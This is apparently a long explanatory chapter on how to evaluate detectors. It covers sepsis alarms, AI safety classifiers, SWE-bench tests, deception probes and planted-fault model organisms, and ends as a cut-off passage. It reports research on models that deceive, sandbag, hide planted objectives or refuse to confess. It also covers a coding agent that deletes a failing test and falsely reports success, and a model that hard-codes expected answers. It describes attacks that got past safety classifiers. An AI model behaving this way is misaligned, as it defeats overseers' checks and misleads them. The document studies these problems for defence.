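The reporters give identical answers on the easy cases, so they get identical scores, and adding more easy cases would not distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the labeller is wrong, which is when people need the reporter.

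Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, because they can give the wrong reporter the higher score. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 training cases, people failed to notice a photograph and labelled the missing diamond as present. The truthful reporter then scores 99% and the imitating one scores 100%. The requirement is about whether the diamond is present, but the labels record only whether somebody judged it to be present, a distinction that Ladkin's naming convention for aircraft sensors would help to make clear.

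Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce a truthful reporter, because the predictor already has to work out what is happening, and translating that into words may be the simplest way to answer a question. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible situation where it fails, without estimating how likely that situation is. Their example shows that a perfect score on easy cases cannot establish that a reporter is truthful. It does not show how often real training produces an imitating reporter, and they do not claim that training usually does.

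The vault's owners could install more cameras, or have the cameras watch one another. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. The owners could also send someone to look at the diamond. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

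## What has happened when detectors that passed their tests were put to use?

Christiano and colleagues worried that a detector might learn to predict what people believe instead of what is true. Hundreds of American hospitals have installed a sepsis detector that may have done something similar. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice the condition.

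### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

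*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts were false. It caught only 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 33%, which is not much better than the 18% that picking the same number of stays at random would have caught.

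Researchers often measure the performance of such a detector by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The Michigan figure was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported.

Few of the correct alerts could have helped. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis who triggered an alert did not get antibiotics in time. In most of the other cases the model detected, doctors had already acted promptly.

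The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites a researcher on the study, who says that Epic and the study team defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition relied on billing codes. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a hospital stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model whose score rises after the order can look accurate on old records even though it gives doctors no early warning.

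This was a requirement gap. Hospitals wanted alerts about patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late, but the label recorded only whether someone later billed for sepsis. Epic replied to the study that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, but raising the threshold could not have reduced the number of missed cases.

There was probably a model gap too, because the same software did much better in some hospitals than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies that measured AUCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Conditions can also change within one hospital. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, less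 than a month after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said they were getting too many. The new disease may have made the scores less accurate, but even accurate alerts can be a burden when a hospital is full of very sick people.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new model was better at every site and every threshold. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, a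 sign of sepsis.

Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour unless a blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

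A less obvious problem with the label is that it depends on what doctors do. To count as a case, a patient needed signs of organ damage, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis no doctor treated was therefore recorded as not having it. If the model flagged that patient, the alert counted as false, and if it didn't, the miss wasn't counted. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use.

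The model's apparent accuracy also depends on which official definition of sepsis is used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored it against three of these definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
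|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and the scores were the same in each row. A company would choose SEP-1 if it wanted the highest AUC, and Sepsis-3 if it wanted the largest share of its alerts to be correct. Sepsis-3 gives the largest share partly because more than twice as many people meet its definition of sepsis.

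Billing codes can track the disease even less closely. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* describes a hospital programme that used AI to help staff recognise sepsis. The share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48%, while the share that the programme's software flagged as sepsis stayed at about 9.2%. Anyone relying on the codes would have concluded that sepsis had become about 70% more common, although staff had mainly become better at recording it.

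As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

### Did patients do better?

The four-system study was not designed to measure deaths. Other researchers have run randomised trials of hospital alarms, though mostly of different systems.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined trials of alarms for sepsis and other kinds of deterioration. The odds of death were 1.22 times as high with alarms based on predictive models as with ordinary care. The uncertainty range was 0.61 to 2.31, so the alarms might have prevented a large share of deaths, caused many, or made no difference. Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in all the comparisons.

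A trial in four children's emergency departments tested whether alerts would lead doctors to treat more children before they developed septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes the trial's design. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports a result of 39.0% against 38.9% on this measure. The alerts also had no material effect on how many children went into shock or how soon they got antibiotics.

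Some alarms have helped. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two randomised studies in which patients got antibiotics sooner:

- In one emergency department, an alert in the patient's record, together with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5.
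- In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait was already short and fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46.

A third success is harder to interpret. The TREWS system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among those with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between the patients. But *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. Wards that answer alerts promptly may also be better staffed or provide better care in other ways.

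A more accurate score does not explain this pattern by itself. The children's trial also used machine-learning models, but its alerts changed almost nothing. In the first of the two successes, the message went to someone whose job was to get the drug to the patient. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that an alarm's effect may depend on how staff receive it and what they are supposed to do next, which a test of the score alone cannot measure.

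### Two misses in 100,000 stories

In a hospital, every false alarm takes up somebody's time. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a problem in which false alarms did little harm. They wanted a language model to continue a story without ever introducing an injury. A second model, the classifier, read each proposed continuation and rejected it if it seemed to introduce one, and the first model then tried again.

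In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made their classifier extremely cautious by having it reject anything it scored above about 0.2% on a scale from harmless to injurious. They tested it on 100,033 continuations of fan fiction. People had labelled 2,447 of these as injurious, and the final classifier missed two. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, roughly ten false alarms for each correct one, but readers judged the stories that got through to be about as good as unfiltered ones.

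Two misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The first classifier, before the training described below, also missed two, and one intermediate version missed three. Ziegler and colleagues note that telling such reliable classifiers apart by random sampling is expensive. If the rate is right, a system that wrote 100 million continuations would let through about 2,000 injuries.

Those stories came from ordinary fan fiction, whose writers weren't trying to fool the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues also paid people to try to fool it, added the successful attempts to the training data, and repeated the process, a method called *adversarial training*. For some attacks, they supplied a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. Later they measured how long a person needed, on average, to find a new failure.

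| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Final classifier | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The researchers measured time instead of the miss rate because the tool accepted an attack only if it got past the classifier, so each classifier missed 100% of the attacks written against it. The final classifier did much better on attacks written against earlier versions than those versions had.

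The remaining failures tended to be milder. In one that fooled the first classifier, a character insisted he was fine while his companion pointed out that the hand he was looking at was his only one. In a small sample of failures that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. But Redwood's own researchers found more serious failures than the people they had hired did. After the paper appeared, one of them spent about 40 minutes constructing a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass.

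The test was a good one if the classifier only ever had to read ordinary fan fiction. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a false acceptance need not cause harm, because the condition that would expose it may never arise. But the classifier was meant to avoid even a single failure, including against an adversary. The test had a model gap for that aim, because the ordinary stories contained no adversary. Adversarial training made failures harder to find but did not measurably change the result on ordinary stories.

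### Safeguards that meet unfamiliar prompts

AI companies now sell or give away classifiers that screen a language model's prompts and responses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Richard Young tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, some from public benchmarks and others new.

Qwen3Guard-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the most accurate overall, with 85.3% right. It got 91.0% of the public prompts right but 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points.

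A drop like Qwen3Guard's has at least two possible causes. Its training data may have included the public prompts or others very like them, or the new prompts may have been harder. Difficulty alone does not explain why one classifier lost 57 points and another fewer than seven. Whatever the cause, a buyer would have learned little from the public score about how well the classifier handles new attacks. This is the same gap as in Redwood's case, except that here the people using the score may not know how closely the test resembled the training data.

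Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* did better against people trying to beat them. AI models generated their training data by following a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised its model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It then invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed every level, one of them using a single technique throughout.

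This is a strong result for a filter under attack, but stopping 335 of 339 people is not enough if one success is a disaster and whoever succeeds can publish the method. The demonstration also covered only chemical weapons, a narrow subject for which the company could describe in some detail what it wanted to block.

### Tests that pass bad code and fail good code

A software test suite is a detector of bad programs. SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems that supplied SpecGuard's tasks, uses such suites to grade AI models. A model receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a change to the code meant to fix it. If the patch passes the chosen tests, the model gets credit for solving the problem. Companies have used SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 problems checked by people, to announce how well their models write code.

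You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the test suite written by the project's own developers. SWE-bench had run only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. Because of this evaluation gap, a patch that broke something elsewhere could pass even though existing tests would have caught it.

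The developers' full test suite did not catch every error either. Wang, Pradel and Liu generated further tests and found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. Some of these patches could still be correct, since a problem can have several good fixes. The researchers inspected some of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of those to be certainly wrong. They estimated that together these weaknesses had inflated the reported success rates by about six percentage points.

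The tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests with this flaw. In one, the tests called a new function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

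These tests resemble the refrigerator contract that rejects a good refrigerator. They required details of one solution that went beyond what the people who reported the problem had wanted.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems from those that models kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82, so at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, have tests that could reject a correct answer. The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because a model that guesses the missing name, or that saw the original fix during training, will score higher than one that writes equally good code from the description alone. OpenAI found evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions.

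OpenAI recommended that developers report results on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. By July 2026, it had also published an estimate of the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

### Looking for lies inside a model

Nobody has an equivalent of the developers' test suite for deciding whether an AI model is being honest. Some researchers therefore look at its *activations*, the numbers that it computes internally while it reads and writes. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

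score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the activations, and the w's are weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. A high score is supposed to indicate deception. This is a simple version of the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on cases such as a model told to lie or tell the truth about simple facts. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, including one where the model played a stock trader hiding insider trading from its manager. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

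That is impressive, since the scenarios differed a good deal from the training examples, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that the probes were not yet a robust defence. A false alarm rate of 1% is also high if deception is rare.

Kretschmar and colleagues tested three detection methods, including a probe, on a wider range of lies in *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. All three methods systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone didn't show whether the model had lied. A probe would be most useful in these cases, because in the others a person or another AI model could read the transcript. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measured how much a monitor that can already read the text improves when it also has access to the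 activations. They called the improvement weak but encouraging.

A probe can also fail because a conversation is long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect when users misuse Google's models. Probes designed for short inputs did badly on long ones. The researchers redesigned them to handle long inputs, and Google later used such probes in its products.

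All these results on deception come from scenarios that researchers built. They knew that the trader was lying because they had set up the situation and could see what it had done. If a model deceived people well in ordinary use, there would be no label to compare with the probe's answer. Nobody has measured how much deception falls outside the kinds researchers thought to test, which is the most important gap here. Probes may also have to work on a different sort of model next year. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models.

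### What the failures have in common

In each case, the test counted something easier to find than the cases people cared about.

| Detector | What people wanted to catch | What the test counted |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Sepsis that doctors would otherwise treat late | Stays that had a billing code for sepsis |
| Redwood's classifier | Any injury, even one written to get past it | Injuries in ordinary fan fiction |
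| SWE-bench's tests | Patches that do not solve the problem | Patches that fail a chosen set of tests |
| Deception probes | A model that misleads people in use | Lies in scenarios that researchers had built |

The easier cases were usually the ones that somebody had already noticed. Doctors had recognised most of the sepsis cases, and researchers knew which of their scenarios contained lies. Cases that nobody has noticed, like the theft behind the photograph, are the hardest to include in a test.

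These cases are weak evidence of how often detectors fail, because people had a reason to look for problems in each. The sepsis model attracted attention because hundreds of hospitals used it. Redwood paid people to find failures. OpenAI audited the problems its models could not solve. Failures are also more interesting to write about. Suppose 100 detectors are in use and 10 fail badly. If researchers publish half the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, readers will find five failures and about as many successes, and may conclude that half of all detectors fail.

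The bias can also favor the alarms, because a hospital that quietly switches off a bad one has no reason to publish a paper about it, and a company has good reason not to. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alarms. Only three measured what happened to patients or their treatment when a hospital used the alarm, and all three reported improvements. The other eight reported the models' accuracy, which is the kind of evidence Epic had for its first model.

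Studies that include every eligible patient avoid part of this problem. The four health systems counted all their eligible patients over a set period, so their results give rates of missed cases and false alarms, but only for hospitals that had adjusted the model to their own patients and were willing to have it checked.

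## How should a system that identifies undesirable cases be evaluated?

A detector needs separate tests of how it handles deliberate attempts to fool it and kinds of case its developers never saw, and of whether people act on its correct alarms. Redwood's injury classifier, for example, missed almost no injuries in ordinary stories, but people looking for a weakness found one in less than an hour on average.

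### Does it match the labels?

The most basic test compares a detector's answers with the labels on *held-out* cases, which its developers did not use to build it. Suppose a sepsis alarm is tested on 900 adults and 100 children who have sepsis. It might catch 90% of the patients overall, but 95% of the adults and only 45% of the children. Testers should report misses separately for each group of patients and, as with the insults and poison recipes, for each level of severity.

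Some of these groups will be small, and a perfect score on a small group means little. Suppose a detector misses a share p of all undesirable cases, and testers pick n such cases independently. The chance that it catches every one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a detector catches all of 300 cases, the testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. A detector with a higher miss rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. If the test included only ten children and the alarm caught them all, its miss rate for children could still be as high as 26%. (3/n gives 30% here, because the shortcut is slightly too cautious for small numbers.)

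| Misses among n cases | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Limit for 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% |

Redwood's classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations, or 0.08%, but at 95% confidence its true miss rate could be as high as about 0.26%. Likewise, to show with the same confidence that a detector wrongly flags at most 0.01% of acceptable cases, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 such cases without a false alarm.

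Evaluators can easily break the conditions for this limit without noticing. If they produce 300 test messages by rewording ten originals, the test is closer to ten independent cases than to 300. If developers correct the detector after each miss and repeat the same test, they will eventually get a perfect score that shows little about how the detector handles new cases.

The limit also covers only cases like those in the sample. If 1 in 10,000 cases is undesirable, testers would have to check about 3 million ordinary cases to find 300 undesirable ones. So they usually write the cases themselves or collect them from somewhere else, and the limit then applies to cases of that sort. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a *measured claim*, such as "the filter caught all 300 test messages", from the *useful claim* that people want to draw from it, such as "the filter catches poison recipes". Inferring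 the useful claim from the measured one takes a separate argument, which testers should write down.

### Does it work on new kinds of case?

When developers choose held-out cases at random, the training data usually still contains cases very similar to them. A filter may recognise a recipe for one poison because it was trained on fifty others. To test it on unfamiliar cases, the developers can remove a whole category, such as every message about fraud, train the filter on the rest, and test it on fraud, then repeat this for each of the other categories. For a system used in hospitals, they could leave out the data from one hospital at a time, or from the most recent year.

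When testing how well a filter handles new kinds of messages, the number of categories matters more than the number of messages. Ten categories with 1,000 messages each provide only ten trials. Even if the filter does well on all ten, it could fail on up to 26% of new categories, and that assumes future categories resemble the ten that somebody thought of. The method also tests a slightly different filter from the one people will use, since the final version is trained on every category.

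A poor test result can still be useful. If the filter does badly on languages missing from its training data, its owners can have a person review messages in those languages.

### Does it survive somebody trying to defeat it?

The 3/n limit holds only for cases picked at random, so it does not apply to attackers, who look for failures and can reuse or publish any they find. A more informative measure is how much effort attackers need to find a failure. Testers should report how many hours the attackers spent, what they knew about the detector, and how serious the successful attacks were. The result holds only for attackers of similar skill.

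The attackers should not work for the team that built the detector, and should earn more when they succeed. The test should also include harmless cases that look suspicious, because no attack can get past a detector that flags everything. If developers use the successful attacks to improve the detector, they need new attacks to test the new version.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest backing up a system that nobody fully understands with a second one of a different design. This almost certainly helps, but they warn that the benefit is very difficult to estimate, because the two systems may fail on the same cases.

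### Does it reduce harm?

A detector can pass all these tests without helping anyone, as has happened with some hospital alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers often make the mistake of defining a system as the equipment alone, leaving out the people who use it. For a sepsis alarm, the system includes the nurse who sees the alert, the doctor who orders the drug and the pharmacist who sends it.

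Testing the whole process requires a *prospective* trial, in which researchers decide in advance what they will measure and then follow new patients. They might first run the alarm silently to check its accuracy on current patients, then switch it on in randomly chosen wards and compare deaths, delays in treatment and unnecessary antibiotics with those in the other wards.

Such trials have to be large. If 10% of patients with sepsis die and an alarm would reduce this to 9%, researchers need about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would then have more than five times as many patients with sepsis as the whole Michigan study. Randomising whole wards requires even more patients, because those in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. A smaller trial can measure how quickly patients get antibiotics, but researchers then have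 to argue separately that faster treatment saves lives.

Nobody can run a trial like this for a missile warning. The best substitute is a drill in which officers respond to simulated alarms, but they may behave differently if they suspect a drill.

### When nobody can label the cases

The tests described so far depend on somebody knowing which cases are undesirable. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers do not yet know this for deception by AI systems.

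*Strategic deception* is when a system tries to make somebody believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. To label an example, researchers have to know what the system believes and what it is trying to do, and they cannot determine either from its words alone.

The same behaviour can come from a plan or from a habit. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. An observer could test whether the dog has any idea what its owner believes by watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has no plan to mislead her, so a detector that catches it may not catch a model that does have a plan.

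The model may also respond as if it were writing fiction. In one honesty test, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The insider-trading scenario used to test the probes has a similar weakness, because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate invented persona.

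Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its answers were honest mistakes, and a researcher who labelled them as lies would be training a lie detector on the wrong examples.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems.

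| Approach | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anything the model says that it believes to be false | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Somebody still has to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is clear evidence | A model that deceives without writing down a plan counts as honest |
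| Train a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | Researchers choose the fault | The training may produce only a habit, or the belief may not take hold |
| Study deception that arises during ordinary tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | Other explanations often fit the same behaviour |
| Hope that a detector built on simple cases works on harder ones | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can check without labelled examples of the harder cases |

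They claim only that nobody can currently show whether existing detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors fail. The distinction matters when an alarm would lead to a drastic step, such as withdrawing a model from use. For less drastic decisions, an imperfect detector can still help people decide where to look.

Some researchers think identifying strategic deception in AI is difficult but not hopeless, because biologists have identified it in some animals. They are most optimistic about AI agents that act as well as talk. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passed, researchers can compare its report with what it did. They would still need to rule out the possibility that the false report was simply a habit.

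### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers can also get reliable labels by creating the fault themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then test whether people or programs can find the fault without being told about it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). A team can play this kind of auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game about *sandbagging*, which is when a model hides its abilities during a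 test.

| Test | Who looked for the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Four teams of people | Three teams succeeded |
| The same game | One AI agent at a time | 13% of attempts succeeded |
| The same game | Many agents, with their findings combined | 42% of attempts succeeded |
| Ten models with planted behaviours | An agent that holds many conversations | Found seven |
| AuditBench, 56 models | An agent that could only chat | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
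| AuditBench, 56 models | The same agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts succeeded |
| Sandbagging game, five models | A team of people, without training the models | Classified one model correctly |
| Sandbagging game, the same five models | The same team, allowed to train the models | Classified two models correctly |

Single agents often failed at the 2025 game because they fixated on an early guess, which is why combining their findings helped. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so their scores may be too high.

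AuditBench has 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which makes 56 models in total. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

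That rule is generous because in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten guesses to believe. Every model also had a planted fault, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

The method of planting made a large difference. Across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone. A company that tested its tools only on the easiest group would have been badly misled, and the same risk is the reason for leaving out whole categories.

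Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internal calculations pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In the sandbagging game, one team prepared two models that underperformed on purpose and three that did not, and gave some of the models distracting habits. A second team spent 160 hours of work trying to identify the sandbagging models. It missed one of them and wrongly flagged all three sound models, so it judged only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

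In the second round, the team could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training before measuring a model's abilities. If the training works on real models, testers can measure those abilities without first deciding whether a model is sandbagging.

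### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A planted fault may be unusually easy or unusually hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. In the sandbagging game, however, the planted fault was harder to detect because the models learned directly when to underperform, so they did not have to write out reasoning that somebody could read.

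Planting a fault can also damage the model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined small models that followed a secret rule when making decisions such as whether somebody should buy a car. The original training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no". They had become worse at general conversation, and some gave no reason when asked to explain a decision.

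Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method and ran nine tools on both versions. One tool, the *logit lens*, turns a model's internal calculations into words. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They saw a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where the logit lens did better on models with more general knowledge. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the damage had made the faults harder to see with this tool. In some models trained on invented documents, the faults were instead too easy to see, because the models' internal calculations revealed the planted behaviour.

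The error can go either way, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't correct the success rates. But researchers can check a planted fault before using it. Wang and colleagues want the behaviour to appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise. They also compare the faulty model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning with those of the original. If a judge trying to tell the two models' reasoning apart is right only half the time, the same as guessing, the reasoning has stayed natural.

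Researchers can also undo some of the damage by mixing the faulty model with the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the numbers that make up the original model, W₁ for those of the faulty one, and q for a number from 0 to 1. The fault is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. Researchers look for a value of q in between at which the model still shows the fault but is otherwise close to normal.

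*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, also argues for more natural planted faults. But nobody can fully check whether planted faults resemble natural ones until someone has found natural faults to compare them with. Until then, a detector's success on planted faults is some reason to trust it when it flags a fault, but its failure to flag one is weak evidence that a model is sound.

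### Wentworth's moonrise problem

If testers can't collect examples of the cases that matter, someone might be able to prove that a detector will recognise them. Wentworth considers this in *The Moonrise Problem*, named after the false alarm at Thule. He agrees with *The Limits of Correctness* that ordinary program verification would not have helped, and asks what else someone could prove.

Wentworth imagines a future system that learns to predict many kinds of raw data, including satellite pictures, radar readings and newspaper headlines. Its designers could also train it to predict a yes-or-no signal for "a nuclear exchange has begun". But their only real examples would be Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he thinks would mislead it. If they invented examples, they would leave things out, just as the engineers left out the moon.

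He therefore looks for the answer inside the system. His argument has two assumptions:

- The system predicts real data well even in unfamiliar conditions. He is willing to assume this because a system that could not do it would probably not be very dangerous yet.
- Somewhere among its internal calculations, the system has its own indicator of whether a nuclear exchange has begun.

People would then need to prove two things about that indicator. The first is that it reflects a real pattern in the world, which any better model would have to preserve wherever the pattern had given correct predictions. For example, general relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton's theory wherever Newton's theory works. The second is that many different systems would separate out the same indicator because they need it to predict well. Ideally these systems would include the human brain, so that the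 indicator would match what people mean by the words.

Such a proof would address the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues illustrated with the diamond example, because the alarm would depend on what the system had worked out rather than on what a labeller would have believed. But Wentworth has not proved either property, and he says his list may be wrong or incomplete.

Wentworth also describes a limit that would remain even if a system learned exactly what people mean by their words. Suppose every vehicle on the road is clearly a car or a truck, and then manufacturers start selling vehicles of every size in between. The words "car" and "truck" would no longer divide the new vehicles into two groups. People's idea of a nuclear exchange might similarly fail to fit new situations. Wentworth thinks the system could at least notice this and call a human.

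One reader commented that when a system revises its model of the world, the relations between its internal indicators can change, so people would need a way to track those changes. The same reader doubted that a separate indicator is an objective feature of a system, and was inclined to see it as a way of describing the system. Another reader objected that nobody can estimate the chance of a moonrise problem when a single failure could end the world, and was glad that the United States and China had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear decisions.

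Smith and colleagues give an example that casts doubt on the second assumption. A chess program may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. Yet the program may contain no representation of a "discovered attack", because it chooses each move by searching through the possibilities afresh. A warning system might likewise respond sensibly to signs of war without containing any single indicator that people could read.

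The first assumption is also a large one. It takes the place of the environment model, since it is a claim about how the system will perform in conditions nobody has seen yet. Tests can support it but not prove it.

### An evaluation plan for a poison filter

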